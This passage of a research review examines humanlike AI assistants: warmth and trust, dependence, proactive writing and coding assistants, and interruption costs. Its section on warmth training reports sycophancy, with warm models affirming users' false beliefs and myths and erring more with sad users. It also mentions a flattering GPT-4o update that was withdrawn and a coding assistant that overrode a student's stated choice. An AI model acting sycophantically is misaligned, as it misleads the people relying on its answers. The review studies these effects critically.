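Sun and Wang's result seems to conflict with Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' trust game, where humanlike cues made no difference. Reani, He and Bao's study of financial advice, *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), helps explain the apparent conflict. The researchers had 1,256 people ask a chatbot how to invest their savings, and varied the chatbot's name ("David" or "bot#156"), picture (a human photo or a computer) and communication style (friendly or machinelike).

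The friendly style made the adviser seem 0.18 standard deviations more humanlike. The photo had a smaller effect, and the name had none. No cue or combination of cues significantly changed how much people trusted the adviser. But people who found it more humanlike trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for emotional trust.

Both findings can be true because the effect weakens at each step. Even if the link between seeming humanlike and trust were entirely causal, the friendly style would raise trust in competence by only about 0.07 of a standard deviation (0.18 × 0.39), and emotional trust by about 0.10. Detecting effects that small reliably would take several thousand participants. The true effects are probably even smaller, because someone who generally likes chatbots may rate the same adviser as both more humanlike and more trustworthy.

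By the same arithmetic, Sun and Wang's estimates of 0.16 and 0.27 points are about 0.11 and 0.18 of a standard deviation. Both are below Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' threshold of 0.2, which brings Sun and Wang's result closer to the null result. The estimates also cover only changes in trust that come through social presence, and a complimentary manner could reduce trust in other ways, for instance by sounding insincere.

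Different ways of measuring trust might also explain the conflict, since people risk money in a trust game but not when they rate a chatbot's trustworthiness. But Reani and colleagues used ratings too and found no direct effect of the cues. Kleinert and colleagues also included a trust game, but left it out of their analysis because 47% of participants sent the maximum amount. A lack of warmth probably doesn't explain the ten-country study's result, because its most humanlike chatbot was warm and empathetic. The chatbot's role seems to be the important remaining difference. People may trust a friendly adviser a little more without expecting a friendly opponent to share its winnings.

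The evidence suggests that warmth has at most a small average effect on trust, but some users may be more vulnerable than others. In Reani and colleagues' experiment, among people who rated their financial knowledge as low, those who found the adviser more humanlike trusted its competence more, and those who trusted it more saw less risk in its recommendation. This link was weaker among people who rated their knowledge as high, and overall they saw more risk when the adviser seemed more humanlike. These are correlations, and participants didn't have to invest real savings.

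None of these experiments tested over-reliance directly. To do so, researchers would need to give people both good and bad advice in warm and neutral styles, and check whether warmth makes them accept more of the bad advice.

### What training for warmth does to accuracy

Warmth can also change the assistant itself. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether models trained to write warmly make more mistakes. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's replies in a warmer style without changing the facts or meaning. A 2025 preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, lists the instructions, which included validating the user's feelings and writing as if to a trusted friend.

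The researchers then trained five language models on the warmer replies and compared each with its original version. The original versions had error rates between 4% and 35%. The warm versions made more errors on all four sets of questions, with increases of 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, but the paper's abstract gives a much larger increase of 10 to 30 points.

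A summary by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models dismiss the idea, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

The gap between the warm and original versions also depended on what the user wrote alongside the question. It grew to 11.9 points when the message expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. It narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

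Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- **Loss of ability.** The warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- **Shorter answers.** The warm versions wrote less, and shorter answers contained more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the average increase only slightly, from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
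- **Any extra training.** The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

The comparison with models trained to be cold is the strongest evidence that warmth caused the errors, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, also tended to reduce accuracy, but the effect was smaller and varied between models and tasks.

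One possible reason is that warmth in human writing often comes with softened truths and white lies, so a model that learns warmth may learn these too. If so, the problem could depend on the training examples. A related problem is that warmth training can weaken a model's safeguards. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) report progress on this by training models on warm, calming replies to disagreeable users.

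The experiments used 2024 models and a simple form of training, so the size of the effect may differ in current assistants. But the problem has also occurred in a released product. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after finding that it had made the model "overly flattering or agreeable".

A developer could easily miss these errors, because scores on the standard tests barely changed and those tests do not usually include sad users or users with mistaken beliefs. A user would also struggle to notice them without the original version's answer to compare. The study had no human users, so it doesn't show how many people would have believed the wrong answers.

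### Loneliness, attachment and dependence

An assistant that comforts people might also lead them to depend on it or see less of their friends. If this happens, the cause could be its humanlike design or the time they spend with it.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice, or with a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice. The researchers gave participants different kinds of conversation topics and asked them to chat for at least five minutes a day for four weeks.

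In the table, a negative number means a better outcome for the user. Voice is a humanlike cue, and the voice columns compare people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. The last column is about how much people used it.

| Outcome after four weeks | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | Longer daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (scale of 1 to 4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
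| Emotional dependence (scale of 1 to 5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

The apparent benefits of voice were tiny and faded with longer use. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialized less and showed more problematic use than heavy users of text.

Even the small benefits are uncertain. The engaging voice led people to chat for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. The analysis compares only people with equal use, so it leaves out any harm that voice causes by keeping people talking. This comparison also weakens the random assignment, because someone who chats for ten minutes by text may differ in other ways from someone who does so by voice.

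The results for longer use are correlations, because participants decided how long to chat beyond the minimum. Heavy users were lonelier and socialized less at the end of the study, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels of both. Chatting may have caused this, or people who were getting lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people more or less lonely overall.

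In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to talk to a commercial assistant about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while another 60 used AI as they normally would. Attachment to the assistant rose by 33 percentage points more in the first group, though the estimate was very imprecise (95% confidence interval 2 to 64). Dependence, which covered symptoms such as withdrawal and loss of control, rose by about the same amount in both groups. People can evidently become attached to an assistant within weeks without showing signs of compulsive use, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate increase in dependence.

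*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on humanlike behavior over time. It compared AI that sought a relationship with the user and AI that avoided one. After a month, the two had practically the same effect on emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and their effects on social health did not differ significantly. The relationship-seeking AI put people in a slightly better mood, by 2.5 percentage points, but this benefit shrank over repeated sessions.

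## Assistants that work beside the user: two experiments

Most of the experiments so far involved chatbots, where the user sends a message and waits for a reply. An assistant inside a document or code editor can also act while the user is busy, and its designer can show or hide that activity. Two experiments varied these interactional cues, one with people writing essays and the other with people programming.

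In both experiments, participants felt that an assistant made them more efficient when it acted unasked, but they also found it disruptive. An AI cursor helped people follow what the assistant was doing but distracted some of them. Several writers felt watched. Neither experiment showed that people finished sooner.

### Three versions of a writing assistant

Yin and colleagues built a text editor with an assistant that ran on GPT-4o and could make two kinds of suggestion. It could propose new wording, which the writer accepted or rejected, or attach a comment to a passage, much as a colleague might in Google Docs. The editor came in three versions:

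| Version | When suggestions came | How they appeared |
|---|---|---|
| On request | In a batch, after the writer pressed a button | Instantly |
| Synchronous | One at a time, while the person was still writing | Instantly |
| Synchronous with an AI cursor | One at a time, while the person was still writing | A cursor moved to the passage, highlighted it and typed the suggestion character by character |

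To find out how human editors behave, the researchers asked eight colleagues to edit an essay while another person wrote it. The colleagues mostly made suggestions because they thought changing the text directly would be impolite. Their cursors tended to move one sentence at a time as they read. The AI cursor copied these habits. Between suggestions it drifted forward, fidgeted and jumped about, which looked like reading. The program picked these movements at random, so they did not track anything the model was doing.

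The 48 participants had an average age of 28, and most had used AI for writing before. Each spent up to 25 minutes using one of the three versions, with 16 people per version, to write an opinion piece about how smartphones affect daily life. They then filled in two questionnaires about the assistant. Afterwards, everyone wrote a paragraph with each of the other two versions, and the researchers interviewed them after each of the three. The interviews therefore compare versions that the same person had tried, while the questionnaires compare separate groups who had each used only one.

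### What writers gained and lost

Participants found synchronous suggestions efficient because they could fix earlier wording while working out the next sentence, and would not have to reread the whole essay at the end. Comments also gave ideas to people who were stuck.

But the assistant had access only to the words in the text box, not to the writer's plan. One participant received suggestions for points they were about to make, and another said it was like "putting words into my mouth". Others lost their train of thought when a highlight appeared, or rushed through suggestions to clear them off the screen. Some worried that comments on a half-written essay would steer their argument. The on-request version largely avoided these problems, because writers could finish a paragraph before asking for comments.

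The AI cursor let people see where the assistant was working. One writer said they could leave that section alone and work on another. Several compared it to sharing a Google Doc with another person, and some felt more connected to the assistant.

However, people who could see the assistant at work sometimes waited for it. One stopped halfway through a sentence to see what would happen next. Another said the moving cursor was "very destabilizing" and made them lose their train of thought.

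Several participants felt watched or judged. One felt that something was chasing their cursor and that they needed to type faster. Another compared themselves unfavorably with the assistant because it typed so quickly, although the researchers had based its speed on a fast human typist's. A third found the experience "a bit eerie, like someone else is reading my text."

This third person could sense a reader while knowing that nobody was there. They also found the assistant easy to ignore, because "there was nobody else's emotion to consider".

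Not everyone minded the cursor. One person noticed it at first, then stopped paying attention to it. This person was more receptive to suggestions that seemed to have taken effort, and said effortless edits would make them a little angry.

When the researchers asked whether the assistant should be humanlike, participants generally said they wanted a tool, and that a tool did not need to seem human. One found it unsettling that an AI was imitating a person correcting their work. Their views on humanlike AI outside this writing task were more mixed. Yin and colleagues do not say how many people held each view, so the interviews show the range of reactions better than how common each one was.

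### Why the synchronous version scored lowest

After the main task, participants rated the assistant as a partner, using the questionnaire described in *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* (Doyle, Gessinger and colleagues, 2023). It lists 18 pairs of opposites, such as "reliable" and "uncertain", with a seven-point scale between them. Higher scores mean that participants rated the assistant as better or more humanlike.

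| Score (possible range) | On request | Synchronous | Synchronous with AI cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence and dependability (9 to 63) | 44.4 | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| Human-likeness in communication (6 to 42) | 19.5 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Communicative flexibility (3 to 21) | 12.4 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| Total (18 to 126) | 76.3 | 64.7 | 77.4 |

The scores fell when the assistant acted without being asked and recovered when it also had a cursor. Scores on the second questionnaire, which covered matters such as trust and engagement, showed the same dip.

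In the interviews, people generally said that synchronous suggestions felt more human than suggestions on request, but the synchronous version scored lowest for humanlike communication. Yin and colleagues suggest that people expect an assistant that behaves like a person to communicate like one, and that this version did not. In their explanation, the cursor helped meet that expectation by showing what the assistant was doing. This is plausible, but they did not measure what participants expected.

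The wording of the questionnaire, which Doyle and colleagues developed for voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, suggests a simpler explanation. Two of the six word pairs in the human-likeness score are human-like or machine-like, and life-like or tool-like. The other four are warm or cold, empathetic or apathetic, personal or generic, and social or transactional. None of the six concerns timing, so a writer might feel that the assistant joined in as a human editor would, but still rate it as cold because it kept interrupting.

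The interviews and the questionnaire also involved different comparisons. Someone who has just switched from a button to synchronous suggestions can easily notice that the new version behaves more like a person. The people who filled in the questionnaire had used only one version, so they couldn't compare the two.

Annoyance may have lowered all the ratings of the assistant that spoke up unprompted. It scored lower on flexibility than the one that waited for a button press, even though the flexibility score includes the word pair "spontaneous" and "predetermined". Separate results for that pair would help to test this explanation.

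None of the versions seemed very human. Even with the cursor, the average human-likeness score was 20.0, below the scale's midpoint of 24.

### Fully humanlike or fully machinelike?

Yin and colleagues conclude from the U shape that designers should make an assistant's interactions either fully humanlike or fully machinelike, perhaps with a switch between the two. They warn that designs in between raise social expectations without meeting them. The evidence for this advice is weak.

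The experiment tested only one of the two designs that have just one humanlike cue. The researchers left out an assistant that waits for a request and then edits with a cursor, because they considered this combination inconsistent. The cursor was meant to show effort over time, while a request happens at a single moment. But Maya works this way, moving up the page and typing only after the user has asked for an edit. If the main problem is unrequested edits that arrive without warning, Maya's design might work well even though it is only partly humanlike.

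The statistical evidence is also fragile. The researchers compared three pairs of versions on five scores and did not correct for running 15 tests. Only two results were clearly below the usual threshold of p = 0.05. The synchronous version scored lower than the on-request version on the total score (p = 0.01) and on flexibility (p = 0.03). The simplest correction for 15 tests would require a p-value below about 0.003, and no result was that low.

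That correction is strict here because the scores overlap, and the total is the sum of the other three. But the repeated dips are not independent evidence, because the scores overlap and all come from the same 16 people. The flexibility result is particularly doubtful. When Doyle and colleagues tested the questionnaire on a new sample, the three flexibility pairs had an internal consistency of only 0.47, and researchers usually look for at least 0.7.

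The groups were too small to show that the two extremes are equally good. The on-request and cursor versions differed by only 1.1 points in total, but a rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about 11 points in favor of the on-request version to 13 in favor of the cursor. Either extreme could be better than the other by about as much as the dip.

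A high partner score also doesn't mean that people were comfortable. The cursor version had the highest total, but it also made a writer feel chased. The researchers call their findings exploratory and rely mainly on the interviews, which support the narrower advice that an assistant that makes unasked suggestions should give people some idea of where it is working.

### A partner for programmers

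*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 18 computer science students. Each student completed three small Python projects, such as an event scheduler and a word-guessing game, using a different version of a GPT-4 assistant for each. The researchers told all three versions to act as a pair programmer (one of two people who write a program together), to be casual and friendly, to encourage the user, and to talk about what "we" were doing.

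The prompt-only version responded to chat messages and to comments that the student wrote in the code. The proactive version could also send messages or edit the code without being asked. Events such as the student running the program, pasting several lines or doing nothing for 30 seconds could trigger this.

The third version, Codellaborator, was also proactive but showed the user what it was doing. It had its own cursor, with a bubble beside it that displayed messages such as "Thinking..." or "Writing code...". It also attached separate chat threads to particular lines of code.

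| Average result | Prompt-only | Proactive | Codellaborator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to interpret each AI action | 34.5 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Disruption (1 to 7) | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Awareness of the AI's actions (1 to 7) | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |
| Felt like a tool, not a partner (1 to 7) | 5.67 | 4.17 | 3.61 |

Students spent about 15 seconds less interpreting each action when the assistant was proactive. Adding the cursor and threaded chat made no significant further difference. Pu and colleagues suggest that help was easier to understand when it arrived at a relevant moment.

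There are other possible reasons. The prompt-only version could not edit the file, so students had to work out how to fit its code into their own. Many of the proactive messages only acknowledged that the student had finished a block of code, which takes little time to read. The analysis also treated 857 interactions from only 18 people as independent, so the tiny p-value overstates how certain the result is.

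Participants found both proactive versions much more disruptive than the prompt-only version. They rated Codellaborator 0.83 points less disruptive than the plain proactive version, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.131). The paper's introduction nevertheless says that Codellaborator "significantly lessened" disruptions. Even if the reduction is real, the cursor may not have caused it, because Codellaborator also added threaded chat, which could have made the assistant's messages easier to manage.

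Students were most aware of the AI's actions with the prompt-only version, which did little unless they asked. Awareness fell when the assistant acted without being asked and partly recovered with Codellaborator, but only the fall was statistically significant. In the interviews, eight students said that the visible activity helped them follow the assistant. One liked being able to tell whose turn it was. Four found the activity distracting, and two complained that it took up too much of the screen.

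These results resemble the U shape in the writing experiment, but the most machinelike version was far less disruptive than all the others, including the most humanlike.

The tool ratings follow a different pattern, falling steadily from 5.67 to 3.61. Most of the fall came when the assistant started to act unasked, before it had a cursor. Every version had the same friendly instructions, so tone alone cannot explain why the proactive versions felt more like partners. Sometimes a mistake made the assistant seem human. When one student told it that they would write an import statement themselves, the assistant answered "Great I'll do it" and wrote the line, which the student called "true to the human experience".

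An assistant that felt like a partner had disadvantages too. One student said they felt less ownership of the code as the assistant became more proactive, and another felt they were "fighting against the AI" over how to plan the program. Others were happy to hand over the typing and concentrate on the design.

### Felt and measured efficiency

Participants in both experiments said help they hadn't asked for was efficient, but neither experiment confirmed that it was. Yin and colleagues report no comparison of how long people took or how good their essays were. A writer who deals with suggestions along the way may save time on editing but lose that time watching a cursor or recovering a train of thought.

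Pu and colleagues timed the projects. Students completed 50 of the 54, and the average time was 16 minutes 46 seconds, with no significant difference between versions. An experiment with 18 people could easily miss a moderate difference, so the versions may not have been equally fast.

The result is still surprising given the shorter interpretation times. Each project had about 16 interactions in which both the student and the assistant took part. If these were evenly spread across the versions, saving 15 seconds on each would add up to about four minutes. Students may have spent the saved time on extra interactions or on recovering from disruptions, or the saving may have been smaller than it appeared.

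A larger experiment did find a measured gain. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked 65 students to program for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with a proactive one. Students completed 12% to 18% more tasks with the proactive assistants, which listed suggestions in a chat panel and had no humanlike cursor.

The proactive assistants may have sped students up partly because they could see the student's code, while users of the ordinary assistant had to paste it in or describe it. The experiment still shows that a coding assistant can act unasked and speed people up without resembling a co-worker.

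It also shows that people may dislike an assistant that helps them. One version waited only 5 seconds between suggestions instead of 20, and offered five at a time instead of three. Chen and colleagues found that fewer people preferred this version to ordinary chat, although they still got more done with it. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) gives the shares as 47% for this version and 90% for the less insistent one.

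### Unasked, visible or humanlike

In the two main experiments, assistants count as more humanlike when they act without being asked and show their work. But a spelling checker underlines words without being asked, and a progress bar shows activity, and neither seems like a person. The table lists these changes separately.

| Comparison | Acts unasked | Shows its activity | Resembles a person | What else changed |
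|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues: on request to synchronous | Yes | No change | More, through timing | Suggestions came singly, on unfinished text |
| Yin and colleagues: adding the cursor | No change | Yes | More, through movement and typing | Suggestions took longer to appear |
| Pu and colleagues: prompt-only to proactive | Yes | No change | More, through taking the initiative | The assistant could edit the file |
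| Pu and colleagues: proactive to Codellaborator | No change | Yes | More, through the cursor | Threaded chat |
| Chen and colleagues: chat to proactive | Yes | No change | Little change | The assistant could see the code |

Much of the disruption seems to come from assistants acting unasked. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, disruption rose by about three points even when the assistant had no cursor. Chen and colleagues' more insistent assistant also put people off, and it had no cursor either.

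Professional programmers had similar reactions to an assistant with no humanlike cursor. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 of them at work for five days. The assistant offered help in a small notice and showed its suggestions in a chat panel only if the programmer accepted. When it offered more help just after a programmer had rejected one of its edits, the programmer dismissed the offer 62% of the time. One said it felt "like advertisement". Programmers were more receptive after saving finished work to the project's history, accepting 52% of the offers made then.

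These programmers also responded faster to suggestions in chats that the assistant had started (45.4 seconds) than in chats they had started themselves (101.4 seconds). Their own questions may have been harder, so Kuo and colleagues' result doesn't prove that help they didn't ask for is easier to understand. But the result makes it less likely that the similar difference in Pu and colleagues' experiment depended on the assistant seeming human.

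The humanlike cursor seems to help largely because it gives writers information, such as where the next edit will appear. The editor could provide this without imitating a person. For example, it could shade a paragraph and label it "checking this passage", then show the finished suggestion all at once, with no fidgeting or slow typing.

Neither Yin and colleagues nor Pu and colleagues ran a fair test, which would compare a humanlike cursor with a plain marker that gives the same information at the same time. If both helped people equally but only the cursor made them feel watched, designers would have good reason to drop the humanlike design. If people felt watched with both, the cause would more likely be the visible activity.

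Other writing tools already use simpler displays. In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2025) had fourteen teams spend a week using a shared editor in which AI agents reply through ordinary comments, so everyone can see their contributions without following a cursor. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people proactive writing partners for a week and let them choose each partner's role and how readily it intervened. Participants valued simple visual displays and suggestions that did not tell them what to do. Both studies show that a proactive assistant does not need a humanlike cursor, though neither compared these displays with one.

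### What stronger models may change

The writing experiment used GPT-4o and the programming experiment used GPT-4, both much weaker than current models. Some of the complaints were about poor judgment. The programming assistant sent needless acknowledgments and sometimes mistook a student's private notes for instructions. A stronger model should make fewer of these mistakes and better recognize when it has nothing useful to add.

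A better model would not remove every timing problem. Pu and colleagues assumed that a student who had stopped typing might need help, but many were thinking hard and did not want an interruption. That was a fault in the rule that triggered the assistant. The writing assistant had a similar limit, because a writer's plan may exist only in their head. Access to notes and earlier drafts would help, but the assistant might still suggest a point the writer was about to make.

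The lack of a difference in completion time is probably the result least likely to hold with current models. They could finish these small programming projects almost unaided, so completion time would depend more on how much the student wanted to check and understand. Spending less time interpreting each action would then help only if the student still understood the code. Concerns about ownership could also grow as the assistant does more of the work.

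Better suggestions would not stop a moving cursor from drawing attention, and they would not necessarily make people feel less watched. A writer might mind an observer less if its comments were useful, or feel more judged if it seemed to be an expert. Users' familiarity with the assistant may matter as much as its ability. Each experiment consisted of a single session, and at least one writer learned to ignore the cursor before the session ended.

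## Interruption, distraction and mental load

Suppose Maya could also comment without being asked. The writer is halfway through a sentence when a highlight appears two paragraphs up and draws their eye. They wonder what change Maya is suggesting, so they stop writing and read the comment. They decide whether it is right, then return to the unfinished sentence and try to remember how it was going to end.

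Each of these steps takes attention, but only evaluating the comment can improve the essay. A plain underline would also draw the writer's attention, but a cursor that moves like a person's may hold it longer, because the writer starts guessing what someone is doing.

Mental load is the demand that a task and its interface place on attention and working memory, which holds the small amount of information a person is using at the moment. Composing a sentence already takes up much of a writer's working memory, so a writer who turns to a comment may forget the words they had in mind.

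### What an interruption costs

An interruption of a few seconds can be enough to make someone lose their place. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014), Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick taught 300 students a seven-step routine whose order followed the letters of the word UNRAVEL. Each step was a quick choice about a letter and a digit on the screen, such as whether one of them was underlined or in italics (U), or red or yellow (R). Nothing on the screen showed which step came next. About every six steps, the students were interrupted and had to type a short code before continuing.

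Two-letter codes took 2.8 seconds on average, about as long as one step of the routine, and doubled the rate at which students resumed at the wrong step. Four-character codes took 4.4 seconds and tripled that rate. Students who resumed at the right step chose as accurately as before, so they had not become careless in general. Altmann and colleagues suggest that whatever a person is attending to keeps active related thoughts, including the next step, and that looking away removes this support.

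A writer has more help than these students because the half-written sentence stays on the screen, and glancing at a highlight is easier than typing a code. The experiment therefore can't predict how many mistakes a writing assistant would cause, but it shows that even a short interruption can do harm.

The timing of an interruption also matters. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 people short tasks, such as adding numbers or answering questions about a passage. Half of the participants also had to handle news summaries and stock market decisions in the middle of these tasks, while the rest handled them between tasks. Those interrupted mid-task took 3% to 27% longer on the main tasks, made twice as many errors and reported 31% to 106% more annoyance. Their anxiety also rose twice as much.

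Both groups did the same extra work, so the difference came from the timing. Bailey and Konstan argue that when people finish a task, they free up attention that they have not yet committed to the next one. The main tasks took about half a minute each, so waiting for a gap between them delayed the extra work by a few seconds.

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke found that people finished interrupted tasks sooner than uninterrupted ones, with no loss of quality. People made up for the interruptions by working faster, but they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. Completion times don't measure this strain, so the similar times in the programming experiment don't show that unrequested help was harmless.

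Working faster may make up for interruptions less well in writing than in other work. In *Do Interruptions Affect Quality of Work?*, 54 students each outlined and wrote three essays. Interruptions during either outlining or writing lowered the quality of the essays, and interruptions during writing also made them shorter.

*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* cites much longer recovery times for programming: 10 to 15 minutes for bug fixes and 30 to 60 minutes for work on architecture or security. These figures probably fit interruptions that take a programmer away from the code altogether better than suggestions they can dismiss in a second.

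### Clippy

The best-known distracting assistant is Microsoft's Office Assistant, an animated character introduced in Office 97, usually a paperclip called Clippy. It blinked and fidgeted beside the document, and its chatty speech bubbles offered people help with a letter as soon as they typed the greeting. Many users found it irritating. Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001 and removed it from Office 2007.

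Clippy combined three sources of mental load that a designer can control separately: movement or a face on the screen, social talk, and help at the wrong moment. Its unpopularity can't show how much each contributed, so experiments that vary just one of them are more useful.

### Movement and faces

In *Social Facilitation Effects of Virtual Humans*, Park and Catrambone (2007) had 108 students solve anagrams, mazes and arithmetic puzzles in three situations: alone, near a real person, and near a second monitor showing a 3-D character that breathed and blinked. Students solved easy puzzles faster and hard puzzles more slowly near the character than alone. A real person had the same effect.

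The face slowed the hard puzzles but not the easy ones, which suggests that it did more than use up attention. Park and Catrambone describe the pattern as social facilitation, the tendency for the presence of others to improve performance on easy tasks and worsen it on hard ones. They had told students that the character was observing the puzzles, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a moving face from the effect of an observer. They analyzed only speed, so the faster answers may have been less careful.

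A talking face can help. Park and Catrambone describe a 1994 experiment by Walker, Sproull and Subramani, in which people answered a questionnaire either read out by a synthetic face or shown as text. Those with the face made fewer mistakes and wrote more comments. They also took longer, perhaps only because listening is slower than reading. The extra time may be worthwhile for someone filling in an important form, but not for someone who wants a quick answer.

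An on-screen tutor might similarly encourage a student who is practicing familiar sums but hinder one who is meeting a difficult idea for the first time. The puzzle results offer some support for this, but they are about speed, and a student who works slowly may still learn well.

### Social talk

At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a writer would take five seconds to read 20 words of small talk from an assistant about how tricky openings are. That is longer than the interruptions that tripled errors in Altmann and colleagues' experiment. But a writer who has asked the assistant a question has usually paused already, so small talk in the answer disrupts their work less.

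A friendly manner does not always make answers longer. The more sociable chatbots in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment wrote more, but the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm wrote less. Offers of further help may add more load than greetings, because the user has to decide whether to accept them. *Precision Proactivity* (2025) warns that individually reasonable suggestions can widen a task over a long conversation and leave the user with more to coordinate.

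The most relevant experiment on social talk concerns the sounds people make while thinking. Arora, Lodha and Siddharth (2026), in *Wait for It*, had 18 people talk in virtual reality to Alex, a character who played a childhood friend in a café. Their task was to find out four facts about his life. Alex took about two seconds to answer, and the researchers filled this pause in different ways:

| What happened during the pause | How distracting the wait felt (1 to 5) |
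|---|---|
| Alex tapped his fingers, or folded his arms and looked around | 1.89 |
| A loading spinner appeared above his head | 2.67 |
| Alex said something like "Hmm" or "Let me see" | 2.78 |

The program picked the spoken fillers at random, so they sometimes clashed with the conversation. Better-chosen ones might have been less distracting. Participants rated the wait but did no other work during it, so the experiment does not show whether social talk makes people slower or less accurate.

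Alex's gestures show that humanlike movement is not always a distraction. Participants were already looking at Alex and had nothing to do but wait for him. But a writer is looking at their own sentence, so a cursor that keeps moving elsewhere on the page competes for their attention.

### Help at the wrong moment

The evidence on timing is stronger. In *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026), 41 people took simulated rides in a self-driving car whose voice assistant told them about events on the road. On some rides, the assistant spoke as soon as anything happened. On others, it spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on what the researchers had chosen in advance for each event. The recordings were the same on both kinds of ride, so the assistant's voice and wording did not change.

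The table shows average ratings from 1 to 7. In each pair, the first number is for speaking at once and the second is for the planned response.

| Event | What the passenger was doing | Planned response | Felt interrupted | Found it useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silence | 3.68, 1.49 | 4.71, 2.39 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | Silence | 3.90, 1.63 | 3.85, 2.51 |
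| Mild slowdown | Watching a video | Silence | 4.39, 2.20 | 3.56, 2.44 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | Speak 20 seconds later | 4.02, 2.56 | 3.98, 4.22 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Speak 20 seconds later | 4.34, 2.51 | 5.10, 4.78 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Speak at once | 1.90, 2.46 | 5.88, 5.93 |

Delaying the message by 20 seconds made it feel much less intrusive, with no significant loss of usefulness. The delayed message about the arrival time came during a break in the phone task, as Bailey and Konstan would recommend. The delayed message about the drop-off point came during a video with no planned breaks, and the delay seemed to help there too.

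The emergency vehicle event helps show how far to trust these ratings, because the assistant handled it identically on both rides. People still felt about half a point more interrupted on the ride with the planned responses, perhaps because they were comparing the message with the quieter moments around it. For the other events, interruption ratings were 1.5 to 2.3 points lower on that ride, a difference too large for such a comparison to explain easily.

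Studies of programmers also support waiting, though they measure whether programmers accept help rather than how much mental load it causes. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) describes a system that adjusts how long it waits before making a suggestion, based on how the programmer responded to earlier ones. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* reports that the share of suggestions programmers accepted rose from 4.9% to 18.6%. Some of the increase may have come from showing fewer suggestions that nobody would have read, which would also have spared programmers the distraction.

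People may not get used to badly timed help, even with practice. In Kuo and colleagues' five-day study, programmers remained unreceptive to help offered just after they rejected an edit, although fewer of them were using the tool by the last day. Writers in Zhang and colleagues' study felt help was well timed when it fitted what they were trying to do at that moment.

### Waiting and "thinking" displays

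Silence also has drawbacks. Some passengers in Hamid and colleagues' study took a spoken message as evidence that the car had detected the pedestrian, and they were less sure without it. Passengers' pupils also widened more when the car stayed silent. They may have been checking the road more carefully themselves, since pupils tend to widen with mental effort, but pupils also respond to light and alertness. Passengers who had trusted self-driving cars more before the ride were happier with silence.

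A visible sign of activity can reduce mental load if it shows users at a glance something they would otherwise keep wondering about, such as whether the assistant is still working. How much it helps depends on the length of the wait. According to traditional software guidelines, a response within 0.1 seconds feels instant, a delay of more than about one second interrupts the user's flow of thought, and a delay of more than about ten seconds loses their attention.

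People seem to tolerate longer waits from an AI assistant. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use GPT-4o for writing or advice, with a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer began. The delay made no significant difference to mental demand, effort or frustration. Mental demand averaged between 52 and 56 out of 100 at each delay. Every group saw a pulsing cursor that showed an answer was coming, so the cursor's effect is unknown.

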